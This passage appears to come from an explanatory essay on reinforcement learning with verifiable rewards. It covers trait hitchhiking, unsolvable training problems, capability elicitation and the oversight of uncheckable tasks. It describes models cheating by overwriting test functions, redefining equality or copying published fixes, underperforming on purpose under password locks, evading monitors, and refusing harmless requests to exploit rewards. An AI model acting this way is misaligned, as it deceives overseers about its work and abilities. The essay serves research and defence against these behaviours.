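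Easier problems can help a model learn to solve a hard one even when no solution to it is available, but only if they teach a method that also works on the hard problem. This is easy to arrange for graph problems, because a program can generate smaller examples. For an open mathematical problem, nobody may know which easier problems are relevant. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) try to automate the choice in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. One copy of a model writes practice problems for a second copy, and is rewarded when the second copy improves on hard problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. No human or stronger model has to design the practice problems, but the first copy gets no reward unless the second makes measurable progress on the hard ones.

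All these methods also need a way to recognise a correct answer. The mathematics experiments used answer keys, and an unsolved problem has none. Making more attempts can still succeed if a program can check a solution without an answer key, as Lean does with a formal proof.

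## What habits does the choice of problems strengthen besides correct answers?

When a rollout has a positive advantage, GRPO makes the whole response more probable, including its tone, length and any shortcuts. A habit that appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones can therefore become more common during training, even if the verifier never checks for it. A trait is any measurable habit of this kind, such as checking arithmetic or tampering with a test.

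A similar effect occurs in animal breeding. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, they also developed floppy ears and curled tails within a few generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) cite this example in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They call the equivalent in language models trait hitchhiking, and track it with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

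### The Price equation

Let s(y) be the trait score of response y, for example 1 if the response follows a user's hint and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over all the responses the model might give, weighted by their probabilities π(y). A training step changes the probability of y from π(y) to π′(y). Write ω(y) = π′(y)/π(y) for the factor by which it changes, and E for an average under the old policy. The change in T follows in three steps:

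1. The new trait level is the sum of π′(y)s(y) over all responses, which equals E[ωs].
2. The new probabilities add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1.
3. The change is therefore ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the definition of a covariance:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose 20% of responses follow the hint, and a training step makes each of them 1.2 times as probable. The other responses must become 0.95 times as probable to keep the average of ω at 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share that follows the hint rises from 20% to 24%.

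This version assumes that a response keeps its score during training. This is true of traits in the text. For example, whether a response follows a hint doesn't depend on which model wrote it. But a trait in the model's internal activations can change even when the text stays the same, which adds a second term, E[ωΔs].

The equation holds for any update, whatever its cause. Because calculating ω requires the updated model, the equation can account for a change but not predict one, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge. They compared its estimates with direct measurements for 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO and found a correlation of 0.98. Because the equation is true by definition, this mainly confirms that their sampling was accurate. The direction of the changes is more informative. Training generally strengthened features that had been associated with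 correct answers and weakened those associated with wrong ones, even though the reward depended only on the answer.

### A correct reward that teaches a bad habit

In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in one set of runs, each prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The verifier rewarded the right option whatever the user suggested. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 16 questions per step and eight rollouts per question.

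They then tested the models on 512 new questions, asking each question twice with a different wrong hint each time. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested the other wrong option. By the end of training, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while the hints had almost no effect on the other models.

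The difficulty of the questions probably explains how reliable the hints had to be before the model copied them. Responses were limited to 16 tokens, which leaves little room for working, so this very small model must often have guessed. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying brought more reward than guessing when the hints were right 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, but not when they were right 10% or 25% of the time. By the same reasoning, a model that could do these sums with 95% accuracy would lose reward by copying even the most reliable hints. Soubki and colleagues did not vary the difficulty, so they did not test this prediction.

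### Which problems select for which habits

The effect of difficulty can be worked out for any trait that a rollout either has or lacks. On a single problem, let q be the share of rollouts that have the trait, p₁ their success rate, and p₀ the success rate of the rest. The covariance between the reward and the trait is

q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀).

If each update changed a response's probability in proportion to its advantage, this would also give the direct selection on the trait, apart from a scaling factor. Real updates also affect other responses through shared parameters, so the formula is only a guide.

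p₁ and p₀ are both 0 on a problem that the model always fails, and both 1 on a problem that it always solves. The resulting zero-variance groups don't directly select for or against any trait, so the problems with mixed results determine which habits training selects. This is an inference from how GRPO works, and none of the experiments here tests it in isolation.

The difficulty of the training problems affects whether a model gets into the habit of checking its work. On easy problems, hasty rollouts succeed as often as careful ones, so training doesn't favour checking. On somewhat harder problems, where careless slips are common, careful rollouts might succeed 60% of the time and hasty ones 40%, so training strengthens the habit. On problems far beyond the model, checking again makes no difference.

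A trait can change even on a problem that provides no signal. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small models had to decide when to give up on a key that kept failing and switch to a hammer. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because training on the other rules carried over. Dropping a problem therefore removes its influence on a trait, but training on other problems can still change how the model behaves on the dropped one.

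The Price equation gives the total change in a trait but not what in training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying it on different RL pipelines and models. They hope identifying the pressures behind harmful traits will let developers remove the cause, and that measurements will help settle arguments that are now mostly qualitative.

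### When the only passing attempt is a cheat

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the verifier instead of doing what the developer intended. Suppose a programming task is beyond the model's honest reach, either because it is too hard or because one of its tests is wrong. Seven of eight rollouts try to solve it and fail. The eighth overwrites the function that runs the tests, and passes. The advantages are:

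- the cheating rollout: +2.65
- each of the seven honest rollouts: −0.38

A rare, brilliant solution would produce the same values. The update makes the cheat more likely and the honest attempts less likely.

RL reinforces cheating less on a problem that the model can often solve. If four of the other seven rollouts had succeeded honestly, the cheating rollout's advantage would be only +0.77, the same as each honest success. In the formula, if the exploit always works, p₁ is 1 and selection for the exploit is proportional to 1 − p₀, where p₀ is now the honest success rate. Selection is strongest when honest work never succeeds, and a tenth as strong when honest work succeeds 90% of the time.

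A cheat can also spread across tasks, unlike a lucky answer. Arithmetic mistakes that cancel out on one problem are unlikely to help with the next, but overwriting the test function works on every task that uses the same test program. A success on one task therefore makes the model more likely to cheat on all of them, including those it could have solved honestly.

Difficulty filters may make matters worse, because they usually count whatever the verifier accepts as a success. Dynamic sampling drops an impossible task while every rollout fails. Once one rollout in eight passes by cheating, the task seems to be at the edge of the model's competence, and the filter keeps it. Sampling larger groups raises the chance of getting a rare cheat as much as a rare honest solution.

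### How often models cheat when honest work fails

A cheat has to appear in a rollout before training can strengthen it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat after training has finished. It used existing programming benchmarks, with tests altered to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3. The models were told to follow the instructions over the tests, so any pass meant that the model had cheated.

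With one altered test per task, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of tasks to repair real software but only 2.9% of tasks to write a single function. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test inputs or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. On single-function tasks with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests reduced its cheating rate to 1%, from 92% under a loosely worded prompt.

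Difficulty also makes cheating more frequent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with deliberate loopholes, each at five difficulty levels. Most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. A hard problem can therefore favour cheating both because the model tries to cheat more often and because it is less likely to earn the reward honestly.

*X-Coder* (2026) shows the same connection in a model trained with GRPO. The researchers read 700 of the model's attempts at programming problems and found signs of cheating in 60, mostly answers copied from the examples in the problem. Only one of the 60 was among the 566 attempts that passed, and it also contained a correct general solution. The other 59 made up 44% of the 134 attempts that failed, and each failed every test, all of which were hidden from the model. Under a 0/1 reward with hidden tests,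 cheats like these would earn nothing, and training would weaken them whenever an honest attempt in the same group succeeded.

### Does training make cheating take over?

When an exploit earns the reward, RL can quickly make it the model's usual response. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with loopholes. It records the first step at which at least half the rollouts cheated.

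A higher rate of cheating before training did not always lead to an earlier takeover by cheating. The choice and order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem all affected the timing. More rollouts per problem brought the takeover forward, probably because they uncover rare cheats sooner. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also brought it forward. One possible reason is that the hard problems arrive together at the end, when few honest successes compete with the cheats. This is a problem for the curricula that developers use to extend a model's reach, because many of them also go from easy to hard. Deng and colleagues also used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to look for safer orderings of the same problems. With the orderings it found, training lasted nearly twice as long before cheating took over.

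Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the effect of the mix of problems more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks that it could pass by redefining the function that ran the tests, and found that including easier problems reduced this cheating. The result fits the formula, because a model that can often earn the reward by solving the problems gains less from cheating.

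Cheating also carries over to new tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained with RLVR on a version of the Countdown puzzle that allowed cheating also cheated on ordinary programming problems. On a set of LeetCode problems, 14% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Cheating rates were lower than on an easier benchmark, perhaps because cheating is harder on complex problems.

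The effects may reach beyond programming. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a model that learns to cheat in training may go on to sabotage research. Wong and colleagues point out that earlier set-ups, including Anthropic's, primed the model to cheat through steps such as prompting or fine-tuning. In their own tasks cheating appeared without priming, but this doesn't show whether the wider misconduct would too.

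### Should developers remove unsolvable problems?

If a problem is truly impossible and the reward is 0 or 1, it gives no signal until a rollout passes by cheating or through a verifier error. Every update it causes therefore rewards cheating or a wrong answer, and removing the problem doesn't make the model less capable.

Developers rarely know which problems are impossible. After a few dozen failures, a problem that the model solves honestly once in 1,000 attempts looks the same as an impossible one, and removing it gives up a chance to extend the model's reach. But if they keep it and the model also cheats successfully once in 100 attempts, about ten of every eleven passes will be cheats. Pass rates alone can't distinguish the cheats from the honest solutions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that even the complete training record gives no advantage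 in detecting wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Its proposed correction requires someone to check whether a sample of responses is actually correct.

Repairing the tasks is often better than deleting them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes agents that were supposed to fix software bugs but instead found the published fix and copied it. The developers removed all later versions of the code from each task's history. They also searched deliberately for loopholes and found many that had not shown up in training and that their clean-up had missed. Developers can also hide the tests, which reduced cheating almost to zero in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss but still allowed some kinds of cheating.

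Penalising the cheats that a monitor detects can fail too. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the full paper on Hu and colleagues' work, it led models to cheat in ways the monitor could not detect. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The method also prevented cheats the monitor had missed, but they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

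The main argument for keeping impossible problems is that a model will meet some in real use, where it ought to admit failure instead of faking success. Giving models a way to admit failure can help a great deal. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for a person's help, the rate of cheating on software repairs with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

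Ordinary RLVR can't teach a model to admit that it can't solve a problem, because an honest admission gets the same reward of 0 as a bluff. If all eight rollouts fail, neither response is reinforced. If one cheats and passes, training makes admissions less likely, along with the other failed responses. Keeping impossible problems without changing the reward therefore risks reinforcing cheating and doesn't teach the model to admit failure.

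Suppose the developer gives an admission of failure a reward of 0.2. If two rollouts admit failure and six bluff, each admission gets an advantage of +1.73 and each bluff gets −0.58. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this small bonus counts as much as a full reward would, and it works well when no exploit is available. It barely works when an exploit is available. If one of the six bluffing rollouts cheats instead and passes, it gets +2.55, while each admission gets only +0.08 and each of the five remaining bluffs gets −0.54.

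It would also discourage attempts at some solvable problems. A model that succeeds at a problem less than 20% of the time would earn more on average by giving up, even though attempting such problems might extend what it can do. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which models exploit unequal rewards by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests.

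A developer could reduce this problem by training on tasks that are impossible by design, as in *ImpossibleBench*, together with their solvable originals. The developer would reward only rollouts that report the conflict in the impossible versions and only correct solutions to the originals, so a model that gave up on every task would earn nothing on the solvable half. A developer could also train good conduct separately. OpenAI describes RL on realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure, and reports evidence that training on a small amount of such data can help.

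Either method could give the model the practice in handling failure that it loses when developers remove unsolvable problems from ordinary training. Leaving exploitable problems in would still be unsafe, because GRPO will keep rewarding any cheating that passes the verifier.

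## What does a failed attempt at training tell an evaluator about a model's abilities?

Training can also serve as a test. An evaluator who worries that a model could help someone break into computer networks may train it on hacking exercises and see how good it gets. This is a form of elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability.

A model can score low on an ordinary test for reasons other than inability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can now download and retrain. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After RL that rewarded compliance and skill in biology, it beat the human experts' score on the same questions.

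The evaluation group METR (2024), formerly ARC Evals, gives further reasons for active elicitation. Someone who steals a model can fine-tune it, and users of a popular model will try many prompts that the evaluator never thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for trying to find the most a person could get out of a model by modifying it. Some developers now do this before release. Thinking Machines, for example, fine-tuned variants of its Inkling models to assess the risk of publishing them (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*).

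A failed training run is weak evidence about the upper limit of a model's abilities. GRPO with a 0/1 reward can't learn a task from failures alone, so a flat reward curve may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that it never happened to succeed during training.

### Training that never finds a success

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested elicitation on abilities they had deliberately hidden (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, May 2024). They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password.

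RL with a 0/1 reward often recovered the locked model's hidden ability, but its success depended on how often the model still got something right without the password. It worked less well on competition mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which was very poor at the task. When the locked model produced tokens at random from a fixed distribution, RL recovered nothing, even though the model still had the ability and would have shown it if given the password.

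Demonstrations were more dependable. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues also found that methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best on password-locked models.

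In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (December 2025) reported a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of every version they had trained to underperform, but demonstrations from other tests did not. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. A demonstration also sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing, so an improvement doesn't prove that the ability was hidden. This matters less to an evaluator looking for an upper limit on the model's ability, because anyone with one correct solution could get the same improvement.

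If nobody can write a correct solution, the evaluator has to rely on RL, which needs a first success to reinforce. A model might also fail on purpose, which Jang and colleagues investigate.

Suppose an evaluator runs standard GRPO on a single task for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per step, and none succeeds. The updates leave the model practically unchanged, so the evaluator has in effect sampled the starting model 16,000 times. This is useful evidence about the starting model's success rate, but not about what it would learn after a first success. A flat learning curve is better evidence of a real limit if some rollouts succeeded, because the algorithm then had successes to reinforce. Even then, performance on some problems improves very slowly, and another method might do better.

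In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, but its score on harder, professional-level exercises rose only within the margin of error. It also scored 0% on five simulated networks unless it received hints. None of these networks were in the training set, so the 0% score shows that practice on short exercises didn't carry over to longer operations. The tests leave open what practice on the networks themselves would achieve.

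Wallace and colleagues blame most of the failures on general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools. They modelled an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing. But they acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so they may have underestimated what such an attacker could achieve.

### How much a run of failures rules out

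As before, if all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At that rate, all n attempts would fail only 5% of the time. For more than about 30 attempts, the limit is close to 3/n. The table also gives the chance that all n attempts fail if p is 0.1%, and the average number of successes in a million attempts if p is at its upper limit.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on p | Chance of this result if p = 0.1% | Successes per million attempts at the limit |
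|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 99% | 312,000 |
| 128 | 2.3% | 88% | 23,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 36% | 2,900 |
| 16,000 | 0.02% | practically zero | 190 |

A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts will succeed about 1,000 times in a million attempts. An evaluator who makes 1,024 attempts would see no successes more than a third of the time. To show that a million attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, the evaluator would need about three million failures in a row.

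A million attempts are dangerous only if failures have little consequence for the user and the user can recognise a success. Wallace and colleagues make this distinction for hacking, where they estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of professional-level exercises. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system might give the attacker away.

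The limit applies only to the model, prompt, tools and response length tested. An average over many tasks can also hide a task that the model can do. Suppose a model fails ten times on each of 100 tasks. The 1,000 failures put its average success rate below 0.3%, but with only ten failures on any one task, its success rate on that task could still be as high as 26%.

Some researchers try to forecast rare successes from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. Its forecasts work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports problems with the usual ways of extrapolating pass@k. One common method often predicts success rates above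 100%, while another consistently underestimates them at large k. The paper's own method came closer to the true values, but there is no trend to extrapolate if every success count is zero.

### Can sampling forecast what training will achieve?

How evaluators should interpret a model's failures depends on whether RLVR sharpens existing abilities or extends them, which is disputed. If RLVR mostly makes existing successes more frequent, then sampling the starting model heavily should show roughly what training can achieve, at much lower cost. But if sudden jumps in performance after long plateaus are common, as in the DELTA puzzles, a model's failures before training don't reliably predict its ability afterwards.

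Sampling a model many times before RL does forecast its average score after RL well. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B on different sets of worked solutions, then ran GRPO on each version. They wanted to predict which versions would have the best single-attempt accuracy after RL, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. Ranking the versions by pass@1 before RL gave correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 with the final order, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 for pass@64.

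This fits the sharpening view, because a model's rare successes before RL indicated how reliable it could become. But the experiment compared versions of the same model on familiar kinds of mathematics and did not test whether RL made new problems solvable. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) did measure pass@k after RL, starting from checkpoints taken early in pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards.

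A forecast can get the order right and still badly underestimate the final level of performance. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. Before RL, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts. After RL, it solved 88.2% within eight attempts and eventually 96.3%. Based on the reported scores, the trained model solved about 32 problems that the starting model had missed in all 256 attempts.

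The starting model's score was still rising with more attempts, but each doubling added less: 5.8 percentage points at 64 attempts, 4.3 at 128 and 2.7 at 256. If the gains kept shrinking at that pace, the score would level off between 90% and 93%. An evaluator who took that range as the limit of what RL could achieve would have underestimated RL.

Forecasts for individual problems are much weaker. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compares 18 trained models with the two 1.5-billion-parameter models they came from. The main analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. Different training runs on the same starting model tended to improve the same problems, so the gains are largely predictable in principle. The table shows how well two measurements made before training correlated with the average gain on each problem.

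| Predictor | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Success rate of a larger related model | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Highest correlation that noise allows | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The starting success rate accounts for only about 4% and 10% of the predictable variation in gains, while the best predictor or combination of predictors Duan tried accounts for 30% and 24%. An evaluator can therefore use sampling to estimate how well a model will do on a whole benchmark, but not to predict which of its rare successes will become reliable. The analysis did not cover problems with no successes, which matter most after a failed training run.

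The gains of a model that has already gone through RL predict another trained model's gains better than the best predictor available before training. The correlation between the two models' gains was 0.52 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 for the Qwen model, partly because both gains were calculated from the same measurement of the starting model. With separate measurements, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 for the best predictor available before training.

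*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) goes further and combines models trained on other rewards to approximate the policy that RL would produce for a new reward. In theory, the approximation is exact when the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones. Both approaches need trained models, which an evaluator may not have for a new model or an unusual task.

Fine-tuning can help predict whether future models will have an ability, even when sampling from current models shows no sign of it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks on which current models do no better than chance. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, the researchers could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have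 the ability without fine-tuning.

### What an evaluation report should state

"The model could not do the task" may describe eight attempts or a million-dollar training run. The difference matters especially for outside evaluators, who often get limited access and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body, says that a valid assessment needs proper elicitation and an analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty. For a task that a model failed, a report should therefore give:

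- **Attempts:** the number of attempts and successes on each task, with the 95% upper limit if there were no successes.
- **Budget:** the token limit, tools and time for each attempt, and the data and computation used for any training.
- **Hints:** any hints, partial solutions or demonstrations, with separate results for attempts that had no help.
- **Successes during training:** whether any rollout succeeded, how many did, and whether performance improved afterwards.

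An evaluator who also reports which tasks are hard for the model needs to run enough attempts to make the list repeatable. Chakma and colleagues calculated how much two lists of hard problems would overlap if the same small model were tested twice. With eight attempts per problem, about 63% of the problems on either list would be on both. Reaching 90% overlap would take about 242 attempts per problem. These figures depend on how many problems lie near the cut-off for counting as hard, so evaluators would have to repeat the calculation for their own tests.

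An evaluator might report that a model failed all 1,024 unaided attempts at a task, which puts its success rate below 0.3% under those conditions, and that 16,000 training rollouts also produced no success. Readers could then see that the model rarely or never succeeds unaided, and that the training run never tested whether it could learn from a success.

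## What does the limit mean for overseeing hard tasks that nobody can check?

An overseer who gives a model a hard task may not know whether the model ever succeeds at it, or whether anyone could tell if it did. Each question can be answered yes or no, which makes four cases, and the table gives an example of each.

| | A reliable check exists | No reliable check exists |
|---|---|---|
| **The model sometimes succeeds** | fixing a software bug that thorough tests cover | advising a company on a merger |
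| **The model never succeeds** | proving an open conjecture in Lean | predicting the effects of a pension reform over 30 years |

RLVR is best suited to fixing the software bug. Training makes correct repairs more frequent, and the overseer can run the same tests on each new repair. But the reward depends only on what the tests measure, which may not include whether a repair opens a security hole. The overseer has to read the code for such faults, and for signs that the model passed the tests without fixing the bug.

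If a model never proves a conjecture, RLVR on that conjecture teaches it nothing. Progress has to come from related problems or from partial credit. Sun and colleagues expect their partial-credit warm-up to work in mathematics and science too, but their evidence comes from programming. The overseer can still rely on Lean to reject invalid proofs. When a proof passes, someone only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. But training doesn't shape how the model behaves during days of failed attempts, because they all earn the same reward.

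No program can tell good merger advice from bad, so developers have to rely on a learned reward model, a language-model judge or agreement between rollouts. Yang and colleagues warn that such feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. Suppose the reward goes to the most common answer. If 40% of rollouts reach the right conclusion and 50% make the same mistake, training reinforces the mistake. The overseer needs experts to read a sample of the advice and check what they can, such as the accounts and the legal citations.

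The pension analysis is the hardest case. A judge will usually score eight wrong analyses differently, so GRPO computes nonzero advantages and reinforces whichever wrong analysis scored highest. The overseer also can't distinguish this case from the merger, because measuring a success rate requires checking the answers. An overseer can put an upper limit on the model's success rate after a thousand failed proofs, but not after a thousand pension forecasts that merely look plausible. The overseer has to rely on what the model learned from other tasks and on limiting the harm a wrong analysis could do.

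### What an unreliable check teaches

Suppose a judge accepts a right response with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and its errors are otherwise random. If p is the model's true success rate, the average reward is ap + b(1 − p), and its gradient is

(a − b)∇p.

Random errors by the judge weaken the training signal without changing its direction, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. They also make it hard to notice when the signal is nearly absent. If a model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, about 57% of groups of eight attempts contain both accepted and rejected answers, compared with 0.8% under a perfect check. Yet more than 99% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the judge's errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for confident prose, training strengthens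 that pattern in the model's answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested RLVR with noisy rewards, very little data, and rewards based on the model's own signals. Qwen models still improved on new problems in mathematics and science. Llama models in every subject, and Qwen models on graph problems, quickly reached a high training reward but failed to generalise, even when the noise was only moderate. The study attributed the difference to pretraining and found that the weaker models needed fine-tuning on written reasoning before RLVR. Poor feedback seems to work mainly where a model already knows the subject well.

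### From easy problems to hard ones

The usual hope is that a model trained on tasks people can check will carry its skill over to harder work. Researchers can test this only on problems with known answers, by keeping the hard ones out of training and grading them afterwards. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that studies of RL for reasoning mostly train and test within verifiable subjects. These studies therefore measure whether skill carries over from easy checkable problems to hard checkable ones, but not whether it carries over to tasks that nobody can check.

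Training on easy tasks can greatly improve a model's performance on hard tasks of the same kind. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, gained 60.1 percentage points on the hard ones. Training on hard tasks was still valuable where it was possible. In another environment, a 3-billion-parameter agent did 8.7 points better after training on hard tasks than after training on easy ones.

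Training on easy problems can help a model solve harder ones, but the problems can't be too easy. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that models trained with rewards for final answers could solve problems more complex than any in their training data, provided the data included simpler examples. Training only on the hardest problems failed, and so did training only on very simple ones. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that used answers to easy problems making up 10% of the data, and improved three small models by 3.5% to 12.1% in mathematics. It also reports gains in biology, chemistry and physics, which suggests that some of the skill was general.

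Changing the form of a problem can undo this. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems, with size measured by the nodes and edges in the underlying graph. Training with GRPO also improved performance on larger problems in the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, performance barely improved or even fell, although a two-stage training curriculum produced substantial transfer. A pension analysis differs from a mathematics problem in much more than form, so this is a bad sign for transfer between them, though the experiment did not test tasks that differ so much.

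The broadest negative evidence comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated the difficulty of questions from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark, using a formula from educational testing. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability is two units above a task's difficulty has an 88% chance of solving it, and a model two units below has a 12% chance. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six benchmarks into ten groups, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

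Models improved most on questions about as hard as the ones they were trained on. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on groups of similar difficulty, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, training sometimes made a model worse. Training on hard questions also often failed to help with easy ones.

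These models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which may transfer less well than RL. In the planning experiment, plain fine-tuning was the only method that did not help with larger problems. But RL doesn't guarantee transfer to harder problems either. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared models trained on five levels of difficulty and found that training on the easier levels did not transfer to the harder ones. Transfer probably depends on whether the hard problems need the same method as the easy ones, as it did in the graph and string-function experiments.

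An overseer may also misjudge how far a skill has to generalize. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with measures that people use, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics, and many were near zero. A task that looks slightly harder to a person could therefore be much harder for the model. The researchers' scores are the better measure, but calculating them requires an answer key, which the pension analysis doesn't have.

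### Weak supervisors and strong models

An overseer might be able to judge hard tasks, but badly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) simulated this by having a small model supervise a much larger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later study with the same design, describes its three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
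2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The share of the performance gap recovered is then

(weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the three accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, the large model has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that encouraged confidence in its own predictions. Results were particularly poor for ChatGPT reward models, which score open-ended responses and so come closest to judging merger advice. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept rather than methods to deploy.

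The large model could do better than its supervisor because it already knew much of what the tasks required. I infer from how the method works that if the model gets a whole class of questions wrong, encouraging confidence in its own predictions should make those mistakes worse. The measure also requires correct labels for the third step, so nobody can use it to tell how well weak supervision is working on a task that nobody can check.

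### Reviewers that never find a kind of error

Developers could train another model to do the checking by planting known errors in documents and rewarding the model for finding them. This makes reviewing a task with verifiable rewards, so the limit on RLVR applies to the reviewer too. The invented figures below show what could happen.

| Planted error | Share of documents | Found before training | Found after training |
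|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| Faulty inference | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| False assumption | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All errors | 100% | 36% | 78% |

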